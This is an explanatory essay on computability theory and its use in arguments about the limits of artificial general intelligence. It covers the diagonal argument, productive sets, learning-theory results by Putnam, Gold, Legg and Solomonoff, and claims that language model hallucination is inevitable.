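# Computability theory and the limits of artificial general intelligence

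## What does computability theory prove, and why is it brought into debates about AI?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems algorithms can and cannot solve. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene laid its foundations in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed. Its best-known results show that for certain exactly stated problems, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however fast the computer that runs it. Philosophers have drawn conclusions about machine minds from such results since 1961. More recent authors use them to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The arguments rest on a handful of theorems, most of them closely related to one short proof.

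### Algorithms, machines and numbers

An algorithm, or program, is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) replaced this loose notion with a mathematical model, the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine writes a symbol, moves one square and enters its next state, following the rule that a fixed table gives for its current state and the scanned symbol. A machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only two rules: if the scanned square has a stroke, move right; if it is blank, write a stroke and stop.

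Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other Turing machine from its own tape and carries them out. Ordinary computers work the same way, except that their memory is finite.

These machines handle symbols, while the theorems concern functions on the natural numbers. Gödel numbering connects the two by giving every string of symbols its own number. In the scheme in the philosopher Ted Sider's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, each symbol has its own small number. A string's code is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, each raised to the number of the symbol in the corresponding position. The symbol 0 has number 1 and the equals sign has number 5, so the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factorising 2430 recovers the formula. A computer file can be turned into a number by putting a 1 in front of its bits and reading the result in binary.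 Texts, pictures, sets of training examples and programs can all be coded as numbers. A theorem about functions from numbers to numbers therefore covers any digital task, and one program can take another program as its input.

A function is total if it has a value for every input. A program that computes a total function always stops, but many programs do not. For example, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is *n* will stop when *n* is 9 and search forever when *n* is 10. The function it computes has no value at 10, and logicians call such a function partial.

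### The diagonal argument

Could some algorithm list all the total computable functions, printing a program for one after another and leaving none out? It could not, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that such a list exists and that it happens to begin with these four programs:

| Program | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁(n) = n | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| P₂(n) = n² | 1 | **4** | 9 | 16 |
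| P₃(n) = 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |
| P₄(n) = 2ⁿ | 2 | 4 | 8 | **16** |

The diagonal is 1, 4, 7, 16. Adding one to each entry gives a new function that begins 2, 5, 8, 17. This function cannot be P₁, because it differs from P₁ at 1. It cannot be P₂, because it differs from P₂ at 2, and so on down the list.

In general, let f(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1. We can compute *f* by running the listing algorithm until it prints its *n*th program, running that program on *n*, and adding one. The function is also total, because every program on the list stops on every input. So *f* should be on the list, say at place *m*. Then f(m) = Pₘ(m), but the definition of *f* gives f(m) = Pₘ(m) + 1. Together these equations imply 0 = 1, so no such listing algorithm exists.

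Adding *f* to the list does not make it complete, because applying the same recipe to the longer list's diagonal produces another missing function.

A complete list of the total computable functions exists as a mathematical object, because each function has a program, programs are finite texts, and finite texts can be put in order and counted. But no algorithm can print that list. An algorithm can list *all* programs, including those that sometimes run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* shows why the contradiction disappears in that case. The diagonal function still has a place *j* on the list, but it has no value at input *j*, and adding one to an undefined value leaves it undefined. No algorithm can go through the full list and keep exactly the programs that always stop.

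The diagonal argument is also limited in scope. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that it prevents a class of machines from computing its own diagonal function, but doesn't prevent a stronger class from computing it. Their example is the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts. An algorithm can list all of these functions, and the diagonal function of that list is computable but not primitive recursive.

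### Four related theorems

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. No algorithm solves it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof. If a halting tester existed, one could use it to build a program *q*. Given any program *p*, *q* tests whether *p* would stop when run on its own code, then loops forever if *p* would stop and stops if *p* would not. When run on its own code, *q* would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so no halting tester can exist.

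The listing theorem also implies that no halting tester can exist. Such a tester would let us patch every program on the full list so that it outputs 0 wherever it would otherwise run forever. The patched programs would all be total, and those that were already total would behave as before, so the result would be the list that the theorem rules out.

Textbooks usually credit Turing with the halting theorem. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor its familiar proof in his 1936 paper, where the machines are meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing did prove that no algorithm can tell whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, which is very nearly the same result. Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis named it in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit.

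Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to program behaviour in general. No algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of the function that a program computes, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and some lack it. For example, an algorithm that could decide whether any program outputs 0 on every input could also be used to solve the halting problem. For any program *p* and input *x*, we can write a new program that first runs *p* on *x* and, if that finishes, outputs 0. The new program outputs 0 on every input exactly when *p* stops on *x*, so testing it would reveal whether *p* stops. The theorem applies to what a program computes, not to how it is written. An algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states, for instance, by counting them (an example from Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability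 of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to check whether a text is a valid proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one of the two. One reason the theorem holds is that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. Gödel numbering turns "program *p* stops on input *x*" into a statement of arithmetic. If a system correctly settled every such statement, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by listing the system's theorems until the statement or its negation appeared. Gödel's original proof instead constructed a specific sentence that the system can neither prove nor refute.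 J. Barkley Rosser improved the proof in 1936 so that it requires only that the system be consistent.

The theorem concerns what can be derived in one particular system. Readers often take it to mean that some truths are beyond all proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls a misunderstanding. A sentence that one system leaves open can be proved in another, trivially so if it is added as an axiom, though whether anyone has good grounds for accepting that axiom is a separate question. The theorem also applies only to systems that contain enough arithmetic. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, as is elementary Euclidean geometry, and an algorithm can decide every statement in either.

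The last theorem concerns compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million sevens in a row have a low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them, while a million random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. No algorithm computes this quantity for all data. If one did, a short program could go through all strings in order, measure each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program consists of the measuring algorithm, a loop and the number one million, so it is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a string that no program so short can print. (If the measuring algorithm is itself very long, the same argument works with a bigger number.) So no compression program is optimal on all data, because the length of its output would give the complexity. Every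 compressor does provide an upper bound, and a better compressor may lower it, but there is no general way to know when the bound equals the complexity.

### The Church–Turing thesis

These proofs all concern Turing machines. Extending them to every algorithm requires the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that can be worked out by a mechanical procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that a mechanical procedure consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, can in principle be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from that person.

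The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is strong. In the 1930s Church and Turing proposed very different definitions of computability, and Turing proved that both define the same set of functions. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others also proved equivalent. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that agreement alone might mean only that everyone had made the same mistake. Turing's own argument does not depend on this agreement. He analysed how a human clerk calculates. The clerk sees a limited number of symbols at once, is in one of finitely many relevant states of mind, and changes one symbol at a time. Turing then showed that a Turing machine can do the work of any clerk who fits this description.

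The Church–Turing thesis is not a theorem, because "mechanical procedure", unlike "Turing machine", has no exact definition. A proof would need a mathematical guarantee that Turing's description of the clerk leaves nothing out, and nobody has produced one. Turing described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". However, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that the thesis follows from a theorem of logic if computation is a kind of deduction and first-order logic can express every step of a mathematical argument. Both assumptions are substantial, and Kripke's proof seems to move the informal premise elsewhere more than remove it.

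The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a separate and stronger claim that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can.

### What kind of impossibility this is

Each of the negative results about algorithms rules out a single method that works in every case, but does not make any particular case unanswerable. For any given program and input, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers the halting question correctly, and the difficulty is finding out which. Sometimes that is easy. Hamkins and Nenu note that one can find out that a program stops by waiting until it does, and can recognise an endlessly repeating loop when it occurs. The hard cases are programs that keep computing without ever repeating themselves. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not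 the sum of two primes stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A proof of the conjecture would therefore settle that one halting question, but the general theorem would still hold.

The theorems also allow an algorithm that answers "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it gives a definite answer. Such an algorithm must answer "don't know", or fail to answer, for some inputs.

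Computability theory assumes unlimited time and memory. This makes its impossibility results strong, since even a computer with endless resources could not do what they rule out, but it also means the theory does not exactly describe any real machine. A computer with a fixed memory and no outside input has finitely many possible states, so one could in principle decide whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. In practice this is impractical for all but toy machines, because one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits. The obstacle to an exhaustive check on real computers is therefore the computing resources it requires, which are the subject of other theorems.

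### Why the theorems enter arguments about AI

People bring computability theory into debates about AI because its theorems can cover all algorithms. An AI system running on a digital computer is an algorithm, and so is the procedure that trained it. Most predictions about what AI will never do rest on the weaknesses of current systems, which the next system may not share. A theorem about all algorithms also applies to future systems, because a faster chip carries out the same instructions sooner and a new design is another program. Gumbau Mezquita similarly writes that the impossibility of verifying AGI is "not an engineering hurdle awaiting better hardware, faster algorithms, or larger test suites". In the essay *Artificial, But Not Intelligent* (2023), Andreas Keller also rules out greater computing power and better algorithms as ways to reach AGI.

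The mathematics is not in dispute. But no theorem in this field mentions intelligence, safety or power, so anyone who wants a conclusion about them has to add a premise that links them to a problem no algorithm solves in every case. Authors have drawn four main conclusions in this way:

- AGI is impossible, at least for anything that is only an algorithm.
- AGI is undefined, because the debate about it lacks a clear concept of general intelligence.
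- No one can prove an advanced AI system safe.
- An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will, is impossible.

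## How is the theory used to argue that no algorithm can be generally intelligent?

In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, Andreas Keller applies the listing theorem to machine learning. A learning algorithm takes training data, such as pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and returns a program that fits them, called a model. Keller treats the algorithm as a way to list programs. If we gave it every possible set of training data in turn, it would return one program after another. By the theorem, some programs would never appear in this list.

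### The argument step by step

Keller states the argument informally. Written out, it has eight steps:

1. A learning algorithm is an algorithm that turns training data into a program.
2. We can number all possible sets of training data, so the learner turns numbers into programs.
3. Every program that the learner returns stops on every input, so it computes a total function.
4. The learner therefore lists a set of total computable functions.
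5. No algorithm lists all the total computable functions and nothing else.
6. So for every learner there is a total computable function that it never returns, whatever data it receives.
7. General intelligence includes the ability to discover any computable regularity in any data.
8. So no learning algorithm is generally intelligent.

To number the possible training data, Keller suggests going through all strings of symbols in order of length and letting the learner reject those that are not well-formed. Many real learners use random numbers, but Keller counts these as part of the data, so the argument still applies to those learners.

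The missing function can be built from the learner. On input *n*, the function gives the learner training set number *n*, runs the returned program on *n*, and adds one to the output. Keller uses the term "blind spots" for computable patterns that a given learning algorithm can never learn. A different learner may be able to learn this function, but it will have blind spots of its own.

As a simple example of a blind spot, suppose a learner always returns the lowest-degree polynomial that passes through its examples, and the examples come from the function 2ⁿ.

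| Examples seen | Program returned | Next value predicted | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 2n | 6 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 8 | n² − n + 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | (n³ − 3n² + 8n)/3 | 30 | 32 |

The learner reproduces every example it has seen, but its next prediction is always 2 too low. More data will not help, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial. Adding exponential functions to those the learner can use would create a different learner, which would still be missing some other function.

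Steps 1 to 6 are valid if the learner returns only programs that always stop. The difficulty is greater than these steps show, because a learner might return the right function when given some odd set of data and still fail to find it from examples of that function.

### Productive functions

Keller traces the mathematics to the logicians Emil Post and J. C. E. Dekker. He credits Kurt Ammon, who wrote a 1987 doctoral thesis in computer science at Hamburg, with first applying it to AI.

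For example, some programs stop when run on their own code, and others never do. An algorithm can list the ones that stop by running every program on its own code in parallel and printing each one when it finishes, but no algorithm can list exactly the ones that never stop. Suppose an algorithm produces a list that contains only programs that never stop on their own code. We can then write a program *s* that takes any program's code, searches the list for it, and stops if it finds it. If *s* were on the list, then *s*, run on its own code, would find that code and stop, which contradicts its being on the list. So *s* is not on the list, and its search never ends. The list therefore omits at least one program that never stops on its own code.

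Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, introduced the term "creative" for sets like the set of programs that stop. An algorithm can list the members of a creative set, and given any list of non-members, another algorithm can find a non-member that is not on the list. Dekker (1955), in *Productive sets*, called the set of non-members "productive". A set *A* is productive if there is an algorithm ψ, called a productive function, such that whenever program number *j* lists only members of *A*, ψ(j) is a member of *A* that program *j* does not list.

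The code numbers of programs that compute total functions also form a productive set. Ammon (2013) gives a proof in *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions*. The productive function is the "diagonal plus one" recipe, which takes the code of a program that lists total computable functions and builds a program for one missing from the list. One fixed algorithm can therefore produce a blind spot for any learner that meets Keller's conditions.

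This suggests building the productive function into the learner so that it repairs its own gaps, but the repaired learner, though it covers more, is still incomplete. Keller gives a simple starting list in Against Professional Philosophy's *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026), part of a series developing the 2023 argument. The list holds the constant functions, always 1, always 2, always 3, and so on. Its diagonal is 1, 2, 3, …, and adding one gives the function *n* + 1, which is not constant. Now put *n* + 1 at the front of the list. The new diagonal is 2, 1, 2, 3, …, and adding one gives 3, 2, 3, 4, …, a function that equals *n* everywhere except at 1 and is not in the longer list.

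An algorithm that repeats this repair forever and merges all the resulting lists into one still lists only total functions, so it also has a diagonal function missing from its list. Post observed in 1944 that any mechanical process for extending such a list yields another list that someone can extend. Ammon writes in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) that the extended machine is different from the one whose gap it fills.

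Ammon attributes the limit to self-reference. He claims that no program can refer to itself as a whole, but that a person shown a program can apply the productive function to it. *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (Ammon, 2016) turns this into a theorem about "creative systems", which apply the productive function to every suitable program they perceive. He argues that no program produces exactly the output of such a system, because the system could look at that program and add something the program leaves out.

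The theorem depends on the system being shown the program in question. According to Ammon, a computer with a camera could perceive it. He also grants in the 2013 paper that if an algorithm supplies every program the system is shown, an algorithm can also list the system's outputs. The contrast is therefore between a closed program and a system that receives new information from outside, and ordinary computers can be either.

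Post, who invented creative sets, had a mixed view of what the theorems imply for people. He concluded that "mathematical thinking is, and must remain, essentially creative", which fits Ammon and Keller's view. But he took the theorems to limit human mathematicians as well. In the same lecture he remarked that the methods covered by the unsolvability proofs seem to be the only ones people have, and in another passage, which Ammon quotes, he wrote of a discovery about "the limitations of the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens".

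### The compression version

Keller's second argument starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Compressing data without loss amounts to finding a short program that prints it. In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, Keller connects this with learning by observing that, given a program for a total function *f*, the list of values f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on eventually becomes longer than the program. For example, the first thousand values of 2ⁿ take up about 150,000 digits, while the program that prints them fits on one line. Anyone who works out the program from such a list has therefore compressed the list.

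Since no compressor is optimal on all data, Keller concludes that every compressor overlooks some regularities, and that every learning algorithm therefore does too.

A program a few bits longer than the shortest one can capture the regularity in the data nearly as well, but no compressor can always come that close. If a compressor always came within 1,000 bits of the shortest program, subtracting 1,000 from the length of its output would give a lower bound on the true complexity. The proof that no algorithm computes the complexity itself also rules out computing this bound. The same holds for any fixed margin, so every compressor does badly on some data.

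The compression argument has a different weakness: it assumes that the compressor must stop and deliver an answer. An algorithm without a deadline can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one so far that has printed the data. Given enough time, it will hold the shortest program for any data whatsoever. It just can't confirm, in general, that it has finished. So no regularity in a finite piece of data is permanently out of reach for this search, and the result is weaker than the claim that every learner has patterns it can never find. (The search is hopeless in practice for all but tiny programs, but Keller's argument is about what is possible in principle.)

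### Programs that never stop

The diagonal version makes a similar assumption in step 3, where every program the learner returns has to stop on every input. No algorithm can list all the total computable functions and only those. Listing them all is easy if the list can include other programs, as Keller notes in an instalment that Against Professional Philosophy published in June 2026, because a list of all programs includes at least one for every total computable function.

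Logicians have long avoided this problem by including partial functions among the computable functions. In a remark that Ammon quotes, Gödel called it "a kind of miracle" that the diagonal procedure then does not lead outside them.

If a learner may return programs that run forever on some inputs, its possible results can therefore include every computable function. However, no general method can identify which of those programs always stop. Being able to return every computable function is also a much weaker ability than picking the right one from examples, and the listing theorem does not establish how well an algorithm could do that.

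Keller concedes the main point in a note to the 2023 essay. He says that a program that writes programs either is incomplete or can also produce programs that do not always halt, which he regards as faulty. By 2026 he was applying the same choice to AI coding agents, arguing that an agent must sometimes deliver either no program or an incorrect one. He adds that each gap or mistake could be corrected individually, but no algorithm could correct all of them on its own.

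Step 3 is a fair description of many current models. A standard neural network carries out a fixed number of operations to compute one output, so it always stops. But systems that write and run their own code can start a program that never finishes, as human programmers also do.

The concession weakens the argument because Keller holds elsewhere in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent* that anything generally intelligent must be able to make mistakes, since going beyond a formal system means going beyond what that system can prove. He allows a non-algorithmic AGI to be fallible, so he cannot disqualify an algorithm merely for returning some faulty programs. The diagonal argument shows that no algorithmic learner can cover every computable function without ever returning a program that fails to stop, but it leaves open a fallible learner that covers them all.

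### What the definition demands

Even if step 3 holds, the first six steps show only that every learning algorithm misses some computable regularity. The conclusion about intelligence comes from step 7, where Keller defines general intelligence as the ability to discover arbitrary computable regularities in arbitrary data, or at least as including that ability.

No actual person meets this standard. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would read about 10.5 billion words. Some computable regularities have no description shorter than 20 billion words, since only finitely many functions have shorter descriptions. Nobody could read such a description in a lifetime, let alone discover it from data.

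The same kind of counting shows, without the diagonal argument, that there are computable functions real learning algorithms cannot learn. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, which is a finite number, while there are infinitely many computable functions. The same limit applies to a brain if it has only finitely many distinguishable states.

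It may be unfair to judge people by their limited lifespan and memory, since computability theory gives its machines unlimited time and storage. But if an algorithm could carry out human learning, and that learning meets the conditions of the argument, the diagonal construction applies even to a person with unlimited time and memory. That person would also have blind spots and fail the definition. Keller can count people as generally intelligent only if human thought exceeds what algorithms can do.

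He accepts this, and in the 2023 essay he offers mathematics and programming as evidence, because people do both and no general algorithm exists for either. In an instalment that Against Professional Philosophy published in December 2025, he calls the assumption that humans can break out of any formal or algorithmic scheme the Creativity Hypothesis. He says that the rest of the series presupposes it. One consequence he lists is that algorithmic AI cannot reach human-level intelligence.

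So the claimed gap between people and machines comes from the hypothesis, not the diagonal argument. If step 3 is granted but the hypothesis is not, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that no learning algorithm has universal intelligence, meaning success across all computable tasks. Most people who use the term AGI mean something closer to human breadth. An algorithm could match or far exceed that breadth and still fail at some computable tasks.

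Keller also thinks that an artificial general intelligence would have to be a physical system that no single algorithm describes, and that it might be simple to build. He expects it to be slow, because it could not use known regularities to narrow its search, and to make mistakes. From this he infers that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, is "in all probability impossible". He also argues that such a system could not lock in a fixed set of values, because it would keep changing in ways it could not control, and that conventional AI will not lead to an AGI takeover. These claims about speed, error and control need premises that the diagonal argument does not supply.

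## How much do the guaranteed blind spots matter in practice?

Results going back to the 1960s extend the theorem behind Keller's argument to learners that make mistakes and correct them. They also show how complex a blind spot must be and what it takes to produce one, which matters more for real systems than the fact that blind spots exist.

### No computable predictor learns every pattern

In the 1940s and 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to write down formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no such rule could do everything one would want of it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates Putnam's argument for a simple task. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and before each bit it outputs a probability that the next one will be 1. Putnam's two requirements then become:

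- The predictor is reliable on every computable sequence. If some program generates the sequence, the predictor's probabilities eventually close in on the correct bits.
- The predictor is itself computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 50%. A program can generate this sequence, because it only has to run the predictor and compare two numbers. But the predictor never gives the true next bit more than a 50% chance, so its probability for that bit never approaches 1.

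Keller's version concerned which programs a learner can ever return. Putnam's predictor only has to get the pattern right eventually, after any number of mistakes, yet it still fails on some sequences.

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) studies a learner that receives more and more examples and may revise its guess after each one. The learner succeeds if it settles on a correct guess after finitely many changes, even if it cannot detect that it has finished. Gold proved that no algorithm succeeds in this sense for every computable language, meaning every set of strings for which some algorithm can decide membership, even if the examples include strings labelled as not belonging to the set. Roughly, one can give the learner examples until it settles on a guess, then continue with examples that the guess gets wrong, and repeat this forever.

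This closes the gap in Keller's argument by showing that even a learner allowed to return faulty programs cannot always identify the right function from examples.

Gold also showed that a learner can succeed if an algorithm can list the candidates. The learner keeps the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples so far. It abandons each wrong candidate once an example contradicts it, and it never moves past a correct one. This method learns every primitive recursive language, a class that includes anything a program can decide within 2ⁿ steps, or even 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, for an input of length *n*. The method is far too slow to use, but its blind spots are limited to problems that take more steps than these to compute.

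### How complex a blind spot has to be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed how a predictor's complexity limits what it can learn. His predictors output a definite 0 or 1 and have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For every such predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. For example, the predictor "repeat the last bit" guesses 0 at the start, so its sequence begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the sequence continues with 0. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which another simple predictor learns almost at once. The table gives two more examples, in which each predictor also guesses 0 when there is no earlier bit to use.

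| Predictor | Sequence it always gets wrong | Predictor that learns this sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last bit | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Repeat the bit two back |
| Repeat the bit two back | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … | Repeat the bit four back |
| Find the shortest block whose repetition gives all the bits so far, and continue it | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | Repeat the last bit |

Each predictor in the right-hand column makes at most two mistakes before it gets everything right.

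The program for a defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its output. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most slightly higher than the predictor's, so any simple predictor must fail on some simple sequence.

Legg derives a minimum complexity for powerful predictors from this. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits. Its own defeating sequence cannot be among them, so that sequence has a complexity above *n* bits. Since the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, the predictor's complexity must be at least about *n* bits.

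This minimum is nearly enough. For every *n*, there is a predictor of complexity about *n* that learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. It stores the number of programs up to *n* bits long that keep producing output forever. The predictor runs all programs up to *n* bits long in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. No general method can find this number, because a short program could then build these predictors for very large *n*, and their complexity would be below the minimum.

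Blind spots can therefore move outward as learners grow, with no fixed level of complexity at which learning has to stop. But a broader learner doesn't automatically have more exotic blind spots. The block-finding predictor in the table learns every sequence that repeats a block from the start, however long the block is, yet a single 1 followed by endless 0s defeats it. (We could fix this by letting it ignore some bits at the beginning.)

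The complexity of a learner that starts from scratch should also be measured by its training code, not by the trained network. Most of the information in a trained neural network is in its weights, which come from data, while the training code may be only a few thousand lines long. Such a learner therefore has a blind spot with a program only slightly longer than the training code. Running that program would take a lot of computation, since it would have to carry out the training.

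Legg also found a limit on mathematical analysis. In any consistent formal system, once *n* is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, even if it does. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor, which would then have a description much shorter than *n* bits. Legg puts the threshold for *n* at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system.

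### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff described a predictor in 1964 that does learn every computable sequence. In its simplest form, it starts with a list of every computable way of generating a sequence, including random processes such as tossing a biased coin. Each item has a starting weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. To predict the next bit, the predictor takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the items give. When the bit arrives, the predictor multiplies each item's weight by the probability that the item gave to that bit, then rescales the weights, so items that predict badly lose influence.

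Sterkenburg gives a bound on how much this predictor can lose while it learns. The loss at each step is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true bit. Over any sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any item on the list by at most the negative base-2 logarithm of the item's starting weight. Suppose a program with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ generates the sequence exactly. That program loses nothing, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 in total. It loses at least 1 whenever it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence continues.

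Putnam's argument does not apply to this predictor, since no computer can run it. The predictor's list contains only processes that never get stuck, and no algorithm can print a complete list of those. Leonid Levin later developed a version that also admits programs that may stop producing output. An algorithm can list all the programs in this larger set, just as it can list all partial computable functions. The predictions are still uncomputable. An algorithm can produce estimates that eventually approach the right probability, but there is no general way to tell how close the current estimate is.

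Anyone who uses such estimates has to stop computing them at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument provides a sequence that it never learns. Even a device that solved the halting problem would not remove this difficulty, because the same argument would apply to predictors that use the device.

Sterkenburg concludes that every learner people can run has restrictive assumptions built in, and that asking whether those assumptions suit the data is more useful than trying to approximate a universal learner. That seems right to me as a reading of what the theorem means in practice, though it leaves open how restrictive the assumptions have to be.

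### When would the world produce a blind spot?

We get a defeating sequence by running the learner and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Processes unrelated to the learner, such as the tides or the grammar of Finnish, don't depend on its predictions, so there is no reason to expect them to produce such a sequence. Their patterns could still fall into a blind spot by accident, as 2ⁿ did for the learner limited to polynomials. In that case the learner's assumptions are too narrow, and a broader learner can cover the pattern.

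Legg also shows that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, computes the *n*th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* bits, the learner runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the sequence so far. Legg concludes that sequences only complex predictors can learn are practically impossible to compute.

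The obvious way to produce this predictor's blind spot is to run the predictor, but a single prediction after 100 bits would take up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A machine running at 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps.

Nobody can run this predictor either. For a learner that does run on real hardware, generating a defeating sequence takes little more computation than generating the learner's own predictions. In practice, the learner is protected from such sequences because natural processes do not contain a copy of it.

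An opponent might deliberately look for a system's blind spots. A spammer who has a copy of a spam filter can try different wordings until one gets through, and anyone can download an AI model with public weights and search for inputs it handles badly. In Legg's setting, learning from these defeats does not help the system, because the opponent simulates the learning as well. A real defender can do things the theorem leaves out, such as keep the current version secret, retrain it on data the opponent has not seen, or limit the number of attempts. The spammer also has less freedom than the opponent in the proof, because the message still has to sell something.

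A predictor with a private source of randomness can avoid losing every round to an opponent who can simulate it, but the opponent can still stop it from gaining an advantage. The opponent can estimate the probability of each guess and always play the less likely bit, which Legg notes holds the predictor to about 50% accuracy. A predictor that guesses by tossing a fair coin is right half the time against any opponent who cannot see the coin, which is enough to break even in a game where one player tries to match the other's bit.

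Practical learners also miss some computable patterns because finding them would take too much computation. A modern cipher with a secret 256-bit key can quickly generate a stream of bits that looks random. Legg's time-limited predictor would eventually learn the stream, because a short program generates it. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many to search, so a practical learner would fail unless someone found a weakness in the cipher. This limit affects a much wider range of learners than a sequence built to defeat one of them does.

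### Do language models have to hallucinate?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they output false statements that sound plausible. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the diagonal argument to prove that no language model can avoid this entirely.

One formal definition of hallucination treats a language model as a program that always stops and turns an input string into an output string. A "ground truth" function gives the one correct output for each input, and the model trains on more and more examples of this function. The model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs wrong.

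We can construct a ground truth that the model fails to match by numbering the inputs and the stages of training, then choosing a correct output for each input *i* that none of the stages up to *i* produces. Every stage is then wrong on all but finitely many inputs. Xu and colleagues infer that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world".

The proof works, but the inference from it to the real world is weak. The proof builds its ground truth from the model's own outputs, and nothing links that ground truth to the facts people ask about. For every model, some possible set of facts makes it wrong almost everywhere, and another makes it right everywhere, because we can define its outputs as correct. The theorem is therefore compatible with any error rate on actual questions.

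Xu and colleagues also discuss problems whose correct answers do not depend on the model. No algorithm can decide, for all pairs of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. A model that always answers yes or no must get some of these wrong. Other problems on their list are computable but take many steps. Listing every 20-character string from a two-letter alphabet, for example, means writing out 1,048,576 strings. A model that cannot produce that much text can still write a short program that does. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive outside information about the ground truth, for instance from a database.

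*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) accepts the diagonal result but disputes its practical importance. According to the summary in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025), Suzuki and colleagues found that hallucinations can become negligible with enough training data of sufficient quality.

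In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object more directly that a model can abstain. They describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions, works out well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. This implies little, because the calculator can answer millions of sums that nobody gave it as examples, and it hallucinates only in a formal world where some sum has a different answer. Abstaining does reduce coverage, since the system of Kalai and colleagues would not answer most questions.

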